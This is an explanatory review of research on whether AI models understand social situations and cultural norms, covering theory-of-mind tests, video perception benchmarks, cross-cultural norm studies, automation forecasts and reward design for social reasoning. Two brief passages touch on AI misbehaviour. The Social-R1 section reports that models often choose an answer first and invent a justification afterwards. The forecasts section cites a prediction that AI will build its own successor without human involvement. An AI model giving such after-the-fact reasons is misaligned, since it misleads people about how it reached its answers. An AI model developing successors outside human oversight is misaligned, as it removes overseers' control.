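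The new stories also keep the structure of the old ones. Models' success on them shows that the best current models can do more than repeat memorised stories, but Ullman's changes were harsher because they made the usual answer wrong. His percentages describe GPT-3.5, not the models of 2026, but his method is still a good way to test those newer models.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

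Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, would still call the tests "broken" even if a model passed every altered story. They say most benchmarks measure only the ability to predict others, which they call "literal" theory of mind, and not the ability to adapt to them, which they call "functional" theory of mind. When a person can predict what a colleague will do, we assume that they will use the prediction in deciding what to do themselves. Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of an LLM.

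Their example is rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every time. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a player falls short of the best response, which they call regret:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\*ₜ is what the best response would earn in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is what the player actually earned. A player who chooses at random averages (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 points, for a regret of 1 per round. The researchers asked each model to predict the partner's moves as well as to play, which let them calculate what its regret would have been if it had acted on its predictions.

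| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move but played little better than at random. Playing randomly makes sense against an opponent who might exploit a pattern, and the model may have picked up that advice from text about the game, but it makes no sense against an opponent who has played rock twenty times in a row. In the same way, a system might tell a social worker that a mother distrusts direct questions and then draft another direct question for the social worker to ask her.

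These models are now very old, and the gap may be able to shrink. In the table, the Chat version of Llama-2 70B, which had extra training to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse than the plain version but played slightly better. But the distinction between predicting and adapting doesn't depend on these models, and later experiments have tested it on better ones.

### Three-second clips

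These tests present stories in words, so someone has already chosen which details to include. The OECD's experts marked GPT-4o down partly for its limited social perception. A team at Johns Hopkins University tested social perception in a much larger set of models.

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of everyday social actions. At least ten people rated each clip on questions such as how close together the people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant or intense the scene was. The researchers also had brain scans of four people watching the clips.

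The researchers ran the clips through 348 image models and 8 video models and recorded the numbers each model computed internally, without asking the models any questions. They used 200 clips to fit a formula that predicted the human ratings from those numbers, then tested it on the other 50. They predicted brain activity in the same way. A high score means that the model contains the information behind people's judgements in a form that is easy to extract, so a low score doesn't show that a chatbot with a camera would answer wrongly.

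The team also tested language models. Because these can't watch video, they worked from one-sentence descriptions written by 150 people recruited online, with at least five per clip. On every rating of social behaviour or action, the best model was a language model, though most language models still matched the average rating less well than people agreed with one another. Video models better predicted activity in several brain regions that respond to moving social scenes. No model matched both the ratings and the brain activity.

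The captions make the language models' success less impressive. The researchers had told the people who wrote them to describe "the actions and interactions" in each clip. A caption that says two people are talking already provides much of the information needed to judge whether they are communicating. Shuffling the words of the captions didn't lower accuracy on most of the ratings, so the models apparently needed the words people had used, but not much information about who did what to whom.

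Leyla Isik, the senior researcher, said in SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025) that the models are missing "something fundamental about the way humans are processing scenes". Her later work makes the gap look easier to close. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, showed 245 people three clips at a time from the same set and asked which was the odd one out. They measured how much of the pattern in these judgements each model could explain. Because people disagree, the most they could expect any model to explain was 0.213.

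Before any extra training, the best caption-based model explained 0.134 and the best video model 0.124. V-JEPA 2.1, a newer video model, explained only 0.058. The researchers then trained several video models on people's judgements of 200 clips, adjusting fewer than 2% of each model's parameters, and tested them on the other 50. V-JEPA 2.1 rose to 0.165 and its predecessor, V-JEPA 2, to 0.172, both above the best caption-based model. Evidently the models could learn much of what people see in these clips but hadn't learned it from their original training. The participants came through a research platform at an American university and averaged 19.5 years old, so the models learned to judge the clips roughly as American students do.

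### Where a child is looking

Three seconds is very short, and these video models don't answer questions. Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, tested models that do, using clips of about 12 seconds that show young children with caregivers or other children. Annotators worked without sound, so every answer depends on what is visible. These are some of the scores:

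| Question | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age, place and main activity | 82.1% | 88.5% | 82.6% |
| Shared attention | 93.2% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| What someone does at a given moment | 95.3% | 67.3% | 63.0% |
| What prompted a reaction | 86.1% | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| What followed from an action | 94.0% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| All multiple-choice questions | 87.5% | 76.0% | 73.4% |

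Qwen3.5 27B was the best model overall. It beat people at describing the setting but did much worse at following looks and responses, which a social worker would need to catch when a mother glances at her partner. The models were also worse at noticing brief actions.

This is the clearest human advantage in any of these studies, but the test didn't include the strongest commercial models. The only two closed models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are small, cheap versions, and a full-sized model might do considerably better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, overall accuracy rose from 69.7% at 4 billion parameters to 73.9% at 9 billion and 76.0% at 27 billion, so size helps, though perhaps not enough to close the gap soon.

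### Decisions made from a file

Many decisions don't require watching anything. A panel that decides an appeal from written documents alone has the same file whether its members are people or an AI system, so AI's difficulty with visual social signals isn't a reason to prefer people for that panel. If anything, the Johns Hopkins results suggest that written descriptions suit AI.

But a case file contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down. In Garcia and Isik's experiment, captions accounted for at most about 63% of what a model could have explained about people's judgements (0.134 out of 0.213). The retrained video models also explained parts of those judgements that the captions didn't. A case file is much fuller than a one-sentence caption, so it presumably leaves out less.

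Live perception therefore matters most during the visit and when someone writes it up. It can still matter later if a panel member suspects the note leaves something out and rings the social worker to ask. An AI system could ask the same question, but it would first have to realise that something was missing.

### Acting on what someone believes

Some newer experiments let models act. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference that Riemer and colleagues found a "knowing-doing gap". Results since then depend heavily on which model is tested.

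*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief task by asking models to make a character believe something, rather than say what she believes. To make Sally wrong about where a marble is, for example, a model can let her see it in the basket, send her out of the room and then move it to a box. Models were allowed to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but not to persuade anyone by talking. The 600 tasks had settings such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Forty people each did 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version.

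GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. On tasks that required a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two older Claude models did worse. People had to pass two simple tasks to take part, which probably raised the human average.

The researchers also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions. At that ratio, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would succeed at only about a third of the tasks when acting. For GPT-5, another leading model of 2025, they found no clear difference between answering and acting, so the knowing-doing gap is hard to see as a permanent limit of LLMs.

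GPT-5's success still varied more from setting to setting than people's did, a weakness that recalls the popcorn stories. Moving a puzzle from a hotel to a military base shouldn't change the solution. The characters were also easier to manage than real people because they did nothing unless the model moved them. A real person might come back early or grow suspicious.

### Coordinating without talking

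*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy played someone with a particular profession. For example, a surgeon and a gardener might choose from "scalpel", "rose", "gloves" and "house".

- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "gloves", which fits both.
- If only the surgeon knows the other's job, and both are aware of this, they should choose "rose". The gardener has no reason to think of scalpels, and the surgeon should realise that.
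- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in only one game out of 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's job, but most of the 14 models succeeded in only about 20–30% of games when just one player knew. When neither player knew, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that hint. The models usually went wrong by choosing a word connected with their own job, as if the other player could know what that job was.

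That sounds like a basic failure to separate one's own knowledge from someone else's, but the test included only one leading commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had also written the word lists, which may have helped it find the intended answers. The researchers worked out those answers from how rational players should reason, but two strangers might not always settle on "house". Each combination of condition and prompt had only ten games, so a single game changes a score by 10 percentage points.

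*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tests 11 models that can process both images and text in a setting closer to a live encounter. Two agents in a simulated room face two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which one and has to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and an occasional remark. The other agent then ends up at one of the boxes.

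Most of the models couldn't produce movements and looks that pointed consistently in one direction. Even when the signals were clear, the agent receiving them generally failed to use them, and several models favoured the same box from trial to trial. A system with a purpose-built component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition, so the task is possible. But all 11 models were open and had at most 15 billion parameters, because the researchers left out larger and commercial models due to cost and access. The result is therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

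### Knowing when to speak

When a mother goes silent, her social worker has to decide whether to speak, wait or drop the subject. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including the strongest current ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,000 questions about videos of social situations. Some of the questions were about whether and when to respond. To earn full marks, a model had to choose the right answer and justify it with evidence from the scene.

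| | Linking cues to people | Choosing what to say | Judging when to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 79.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.3% | 79.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 74.9% | 33.0% |

Timing was the weakest ability for all 17 models. The marking was strict, since a correct answer with ordinary justification earned only about 69% of the marks, but the same rule applied to every ability. Even when the models got the timing right, another AI system judged that their evidence was weak or contradicted the scene in 49.7% of cases, compared with 7.6% for other multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among eight commercial models answered 57.6% of the timing questions correctly, while the best commercial model alone answered 66.7%.

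Five researchers with psychology backgrounds had to agree on every question and answer, so the expected answers are probably sensible, but their agreement doesn't measure how often an ordinary person would get the timing right. The videos may also matter less than the test's design implies. One smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 64.0% across all the abilities when given only the questions, and 76.5% when also given the video and sound.

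## Whether AI understands cultures other than the best documented ones

The mother's silence is hard to interpret partly because she and the social worker may come from different cultures. The study in which GPT-4.5 beat individual Americans at estimating American norms doesn't show how well a model handles such differences. Repeating the test in Kenya or Iran wouldn't show this either, because people in different countries agree about everyday behaviour to a surprising extent. A system could do fairly well almost everywhere by giving the same answers for every country.

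The evidence for this agreement comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, conducted in 90 societies and reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. The 25,422 participants each rated some of these on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, so an ordinary act is usually about as acceptable abroad as it is at home in the same situation.

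People need cultural knowledge for cases where the right answer differs between societies, and these differences don't follow a single scale from strict countries to lenient ones. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park. A system that knew only which countries are strict would get one of those norms wrong.

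### Two ways to get a difference wrong

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey to test whether LLMs can predict these differences. As in the American study, the models estimated the average rating of each scenario, but they did so separately for each society. The researchers tested GPT-5 first, then GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

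"Underestimate" and "misrepresent" are separate errors. Suppose people in two societies rate eating on a bus, and two models estimate the averages (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Society A | Society B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Model 1 correctly predicts that people in society A are more relaxed about eating on a bus than people in society B, but its predicted gap is only 44% of the real one (0.7 compared with 1.6). Model 2 predicts an equally small gap in the wrong direction. A visitor from A who relied on it would expect people in B to mind less than people at home, when they mind more.

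With 90 societies, the researchers measured the size of the differences by the standard deviation, which describes how widely the societies' averages are spread. For each scenario they calculated

size ratio = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey averages across societies

A ratio of 1 is correct, and anything below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar. The researchers also correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies to measure how well the estimates distinguished more accepting societies from less accepting ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the pattern was exactly right, and 0 would mean the estimates had no linear relation to the survey. The correlation ignores the overall size of the differences, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

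| | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Respondents beaten, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models predicted well which scenarios people in a typical society find more acceptable, but they predicted only weakly which societies find a given scenario more acceptable. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies. Survey noise explains some of the shortfall, since a typical average is based on about 54 people. But correcting for noise raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the size ratios only to about 0.5.

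The last column gives the share of people whose own ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates were. GPT-5 beat at least 97% of participants in the American study, but an average of 55% here, ranging from 5% in one society to 94% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 beat far more people than the other models, yet it had the lowest correlation across societies. It seems to have beaten more people mainly because it had less of a tendency to rate everything too harshly. Beating individuals at estimating their own society's norms is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how that society differs from others.

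### Kissing, talking and the West

The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.12 for bargaining and for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models. Correlations were generally higher for behaviours that people thought critics would find vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues had noticed this pattern in GPT-5's results and predicted it for the other three models before testing them.

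They suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. That seems plausible, since a travel guide is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than to explain how people feel about chatting on the bus. The explanation is provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours. If it is right, AI may do poorly on the home visit, where the norms that matter (how long to wait for an answer, whether to ask directly) are probably more like those for talking than those for kissing.

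It is less clear that the models know the best documented societies better. Their errors were smaller in more developed countries, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The researchers also measured how much of each society's difference from the world average the models captured. When a Western society rated a scenario one point above that average, the models tended to put it only 0.18 to 0.29 points above, compared with 0.18 to 0.33 for African societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. These figures give little sign that the models understand Western societies especially well. They don't show that the models know Asia better either, because survey noise lowers the figures most where the real differences are small, which may be the case in the West.

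When the prompt named no society, though, the models defaulted to Western ones. Three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia. Yet for every model, the actual norms of at least three other societies were closer to these answers than what Americans in the survey had said.

### Asking in the local language

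The survey had used local languages, while the main test used English prompts. To see whether the language mattered, the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's questionnaire. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers differed more between societies, though still not enough.

More spread didn't always mean more knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6's size ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so most of the added difference apparently didn't match the real differences. Comparing Algeria and Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model captured how the two countries differ, in English or in Arabic.

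The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not representative. In the average society, 70% of respondents were students. Yet the differences it found in values, such as belief in God, matched those in representative surveys fairly well, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely changed its accuracy. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, and the researchers set Gemini's reasoning budget to the minimum. Newer models that reason at length might do better.

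### When "be my guest" means "please pay"

Choosing a number on a scale is also very different from taking part in a conversation. In Iran, a taxi driver may end a ride by telling the passenger "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and would insist on paying.

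*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduced 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. Persian norms call for taarof in 70% of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. Five models gave free-form replies to each scenario, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the norm required. Its verdicts agreed with human ones in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11, including a group of heritage speakers, who usually learned Persian from their families while living elsewhere.

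| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranian participants and made some of the same mistakes. Both groups justified replies with ideas about gender, such as that men should pay, when the norm applied to everyone. One non-Iranian participant answered a host's ritual "I won't take no for an answer" with "Excuse me? I said no!" Being polite in general was not enough. An automatic classifier rated 84% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as at least somewhat polite, but only 42% of its replies met Persian expectations when the situation called for taarof.

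Prompting in Persian made a much bigger difference here than prompting in local languages did in the norm study. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Perhaps a model writing in Persian reproduces ritual phrases from its Persian training data, which can't help when the answer is only a number. The models all date from 2024. The human scores are rough because each group had 11 people, but the gap between native speakers and outsiders is too large to be mainly due to chance in who took part.

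### Missing data or unwritten knowledge

The cultural gap has two main explanations. One is that the training data contain too little about most cultures, in which case more text or further training with local material would close the gap. The other is that much of what members of a culture know is not written down, because everyone around them takes it for granted or because members disagree about it.

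Tests in Chinese fit the missing-data explanation. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave eight models matching English and Mandarin questions about what speakers mean by jokes, irony and hints, along with questions from television comedies in each language. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 93% in both languages. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% in English to 54% in Chinese, while the Chinese models Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored four or five points higher in Chinese. A strong model therefore need not do worse in a language with an enormous written record, and where a model was developed seems to matter. The comedies were harder. Gemini chose the right ending for every joke written for a test, but for only 78% of those from *The Big Bang Theory* and 85% of those from the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*.

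In the taarof study, Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on examples of good and bad replies to 345 of their scenarios. On the other 105, its accuracy in cases where taarof was expected rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. But a version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained on a large amount of general Persian text scored only 40.7% across all the scenarios where taarof was expected, no better than the original.

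Supporters of either explanation could cite this result. It shows that a model can learn a custom quickly once somebody has spelled it out. But the researchers took their rules from 15 academic and cultural references, so scholars had already described taarof in detail. A custom that nobody had described would have no answer key, so it would be unlikely to appear in a test like this. Tests of cultural knowledge therefore tend to leave out unwritten customs, unless researchers ask people directly, as the 90-society survey did. That survey's near-zero correlations for talking and reading a newspaper are the best evidence for the second explanation.

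Unwritten norms might still be predictable. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours across 42 societies. They used only how much concern a behaviour evokes, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. An AI system could perhaps use a society's sensitivities to infer a norm that was missing from its training data. This may not work as well for norms about talking on a bus, because contentious behaviours are the kind that people discuss openly.

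Some of the gap may also come from models not using knowledge they already have. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, which anyone can look up. A user who mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac should get an answer in Celsius. After two such clues, the models could name the user's country almost perfectly when asked, but they often answered in the wrong units. When prompted to work out the user's background first, the best models closed that gap, but smaller ones didn't. Similarly, including 12 examples of taarof in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6% without any further training.

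These explanations lead to different expectations for the next generation of models:

- If data are missing, accuracy should rise for all kinds of behaviour as developers add text from more places, and it should rise most for the societies that gain the most text. Models trained locally should beat larger general ones on their own culture.
- If the knowledge is unwritten, more text should improve the estimates for kissing and flirting but leave those for talking close to where they are. Progress would have to come from asking people, through surveys or examples that members of the culture write. Where members disagree, the most a model could do is report how opinion divides.
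- If models have the knowledge but don't use it, longer reasoning and better prompts should help even without new data.

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on the 90-society test, but GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether newer models are improving. Future models may also have trained on the survey's answers, which are public, so a fair test would use behaviours that were not in the survey.

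Norms also change, so even a well-trained model could be out of date. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models how norms in 26 societies had shifted over 20 years. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right about the direction of change in 56% of the scenarios. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

### Outsiders get it wrong too

The person who now decides about an Iranian family often comes from outside the culture, so the models' scores are worth comparing with outsiders' as well as native speakers'. On taarof, the models matched the non-Iranians. An agency with no Persian speakers would have lost little by relying on the models, but one with an Iranian caseworker would have replaced someone who was right about twice as often.

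The non-Iranians in that study were lay people, however. A social worker who has spent years with Iranian families would presumably score above 42%, and perhaps as high as the heritage speakers, but the lay people's scores can't show whether that's true. DeepSeek V3 scored above the heritage speakers' 60% when it worked in Persian, though they had answered the English version.

The 90-society study did not include outsiders' guesses, such as Swedes' guesses about what Kenyans think. Its data still allow a rough comparison between the models and the least informed kind of outsider, someone who assumes that every society is like their own. That person would give all 90 societies the same rating, for a size ratio of zero, and could not tell which societies were stricter. The models do better than that. It is not known whether they also do better than an experienced professional, but researchers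 could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same questions to social workers or nurses who work with people from the societies concerned.

The survey behind the 90-society test treats Australia as one society, but the mother on the home visit belongs to a minority within it. A model with a perfect score would know what the average Australian respondent finds appropriate, but it could still be wrong about what people in her community do when someone asks a direct question.

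## Forecasts, and why researchers and practitioners disagree

Professionals who want to keep making the decisions until AI catches up need to know roughly how long that will take, but no forecaster seems to have asked that question directly. The available forecasts are for related milestones, such as the automation of jobs or the arrival of AGI. Any of these could come years before or after AI can interpret the mother's silence as well as a good social worker can.

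### A date that moved by 20 years

The consulting firm McKinsey has come closest to forecasting when AI will match human social understanding. In 2017, and again in 2023, it drew on experts' assessments of when technology would match people at various abilities used in work. These included social and emotional sensing (roughly, noticing how someone feels), reasoning (working out what that means) and output (responding suitably). The experts assessed when technology would match the median person and when it would match the top quarter of people, and their estimates spanned a range of years.

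Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described the new results in the Deseret News in July 2023. He wrote that the estimated date for matching the top quarter of people at social and emotional sensing and reasoning was now about the mid-2030s, 20 to 25 years earlier than before. That would put the 2017 estimate at roughly 2055 to 2060. He also gave the mid-2030s for social and emotional output.

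According to Orrell, the top-quarter dates for creativity and for generating language also became 20 to 25 years earlier. For the lower standard of median human performance, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* revises the company's 2017 estimate of the earliest year in which technology might understand language as well as people do from 2027 to 2023.

The new estimates came out within a year of ChatGPT's release. The developers of the OECD's scale warn that a fluent chatbot can easily seem more socially able than it is, and this may have influenced the experts. McKinsey also found that the gap between the early and late years had narrowed since 2017, and took this as a sign of greater confidence. That confidence is a little surprising because the experts had just moved a date by two decades, but they may have felt that ChatGPT had answered a question that was still open in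 2017.

Later tests partly support them. By 2025, LLMs beat the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence, about ten years before the mid-2030s, though the average person is a lower standard than the top quarter. But the leading models of 2026 still did badly at judging when to respond to people in videos, so the mid-2030s could still be too early for sensing.

McKinsey's more recent work sounds more cautious. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, including through abilities researchers have demonstrated only in the lab. But they expect work that relies heavily on social and emotional skills to stay largely out of reach, even if employers adopt everything available. Their examples are a teacher reading a student's expression and a salesperson sensing that a client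 is losing interest.

McKinsey's analysts estimate that about 32% of US work hours require social and emotional skills, and that current technology could take over roughly 28% of those hours, compared with about 71% of the rest. Because the estimate covers only what technology can do now, it doesn't contradict a forecast for the mid-2030s, but it suggests that the analysts thought technology still had a long way to go in 2025.

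In McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age*, Yee and colleagues also score how much automation could change each skill by 2030. Leadership, coaching and negotiation are among the less exposed skills. If employers adopt AI at a moderate pace, the scores range from about 23% for a skill at the 25th percentile of exposure to 33% for one at the 75th. If they adopt it early, the range is 43% to 59%. The pace of adoption therefore affects the scores more than the difference between those two skills does, which makes the index hard to use as a measure of what AI can do.

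Forecasts of when employers will adopt AI differ from forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work. In 2023, McKinsey expected employers to automate half of all work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Its earlier range was 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. These dates account for the cost of AI compared with wages and the time new technology takes to spread. An AI system could match social workers' ability in 2035 and still be rarely used in social work ten years later.

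### Frey and Osborne's bottleneck

In *The future of employment*, first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford predicted that the need for social intelligence would hold back automation. They thought persuasion and negotiation would be hard to automate because algorithms couldn't recognise people's emotions and respond to them in real time. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and put about 47% of US jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%.

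In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) reconsider this claim and conclude that LLMs have narrowed the bottleneck. Besides the emotional intelligence tests, they cite a study in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human ones. They also cite a comparison of answers to medical questions, in which people's answers offered more hope and comfort and ChatGPT's were more neutral. They think AI may need further development before it suits jobs that rely heavily on emotional intelligence.

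All of this evidence comes from text, whereas Frey and Osborne's argument was about responding to emotions in real time. An LLM can write a funny joke without watching anyone's face. Their claim has clearly turned out wrong for written persuasion, where AI has beaten elite debaters, but it may still be right for live conversation.

Broady and colleagues also compared the original probabilities with changes in employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and by 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. Without fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%, the high-risk occupations would show an average fall of about 6%, the same as the moderate-risk ones.

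The low-risk jobs did better, as Frey and Osborne would have expected, but that isn't much of a test of their claim about social intelligence. Some of the jobs that involve a lot of dealing with people went against their estimates:

| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Hosts and hostesses | 97% | +1% |
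| Sales representatives of services | 85% | +14% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% |
| Massage therapists | 54% | −10% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | +15% |
| Management analysts | 13% | +26% |

Massage therapists presumably didn't lose work to AI. The period includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues stress that their figures don't show what caused any of the changes. The comparison also leaves out social workers, nurses, judges and schoolteachers, because it covers only occupations at the top and bottom of a ranking of how far AI can help with each job. The ranking is based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and the professions that appeal most often to social context mostly fall in the middle of it.

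### What the AGI forecasts cover

A forecast of AGI should in principle include social understanding, but how much depends on the definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those occupations presumably include judges and therapists, so an AI that met the definition would meet almost any standard of social understanding for work that doesn't require a body.

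The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) expects it in 2047. The definition covers every occupation, so these dates are for the last one AI matches. AI could match social workers well before 2050 if another job turns out to be harder. In a separate 2026 report on AI research, the institute also warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

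People who build AI often give much earlier dates, but for other achievements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly software tasks, doubles every four to four and a half months.

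None of these achievements requires an AI system to tell a pause from a refusal. A system that designed its own successor might well learn to tell them apart soon afterwards, if it found better ways to train models on social situations. But there is a particular reason to doubt that this further step would be as quick as progress on code.

### A computer can test code

Suppose developers want a model to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. They prepare tests to check that it returns "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for 2025 and 1900. The model writes thousands of versions, a computer runs each one in a fraction of a second, and training makes the successful versions more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Nobody has to read the attempts, and the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

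Now suppose the model suggests that the mother went silent because she was afraid of seeming neglectful. There is no test to run. The mother could confirm it, but perhaps not for weeks, and she might agree only to be polite. If the social worker believes a wrong explanation and closes the referral, she may never find out it was wrong. A panel of experts could judge the explanation sooner, but they would be slower and more expensive than a computer, and they might disagree.

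Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) make much the same point in *Social-R1*. Social situations can be read in several ways and depend on context, so they don't offer the kind of verification that has made reinforcement learning so effective in mathematics and programming. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Microsoft and Princeton, then tried to supply that verification.

### Scoring social reasoning

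ToMBench-Hard is a test of 800 multiple-choice questions, with an answer key that three annotators helped settle. Like Ullman's altered popcorn stories, the questions change what characters can see or know, so that familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Human experts scored nearly 90%. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had scored 87–88% on an easier test, but scored below 61% on this one.

With an answer key, a computer can check a social question as easily as a leap year. But a model can choose the right option for a bad reason, and Wu and colleagues found that models often pick an option first and construct a justification afterwards. They therefore scored the reasoning as well. Leaving out the weights, the reward for each attempt was:

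reward = format × (answer + structure + content) × length

- The answer score depends on whether the model chose the right option.
- For structure, GPT-4o judges whether the model noticed the social cues, interpreted them, worked out people's goals and only then chose a response.
- For content, another AI model scores whether each step fits the story.
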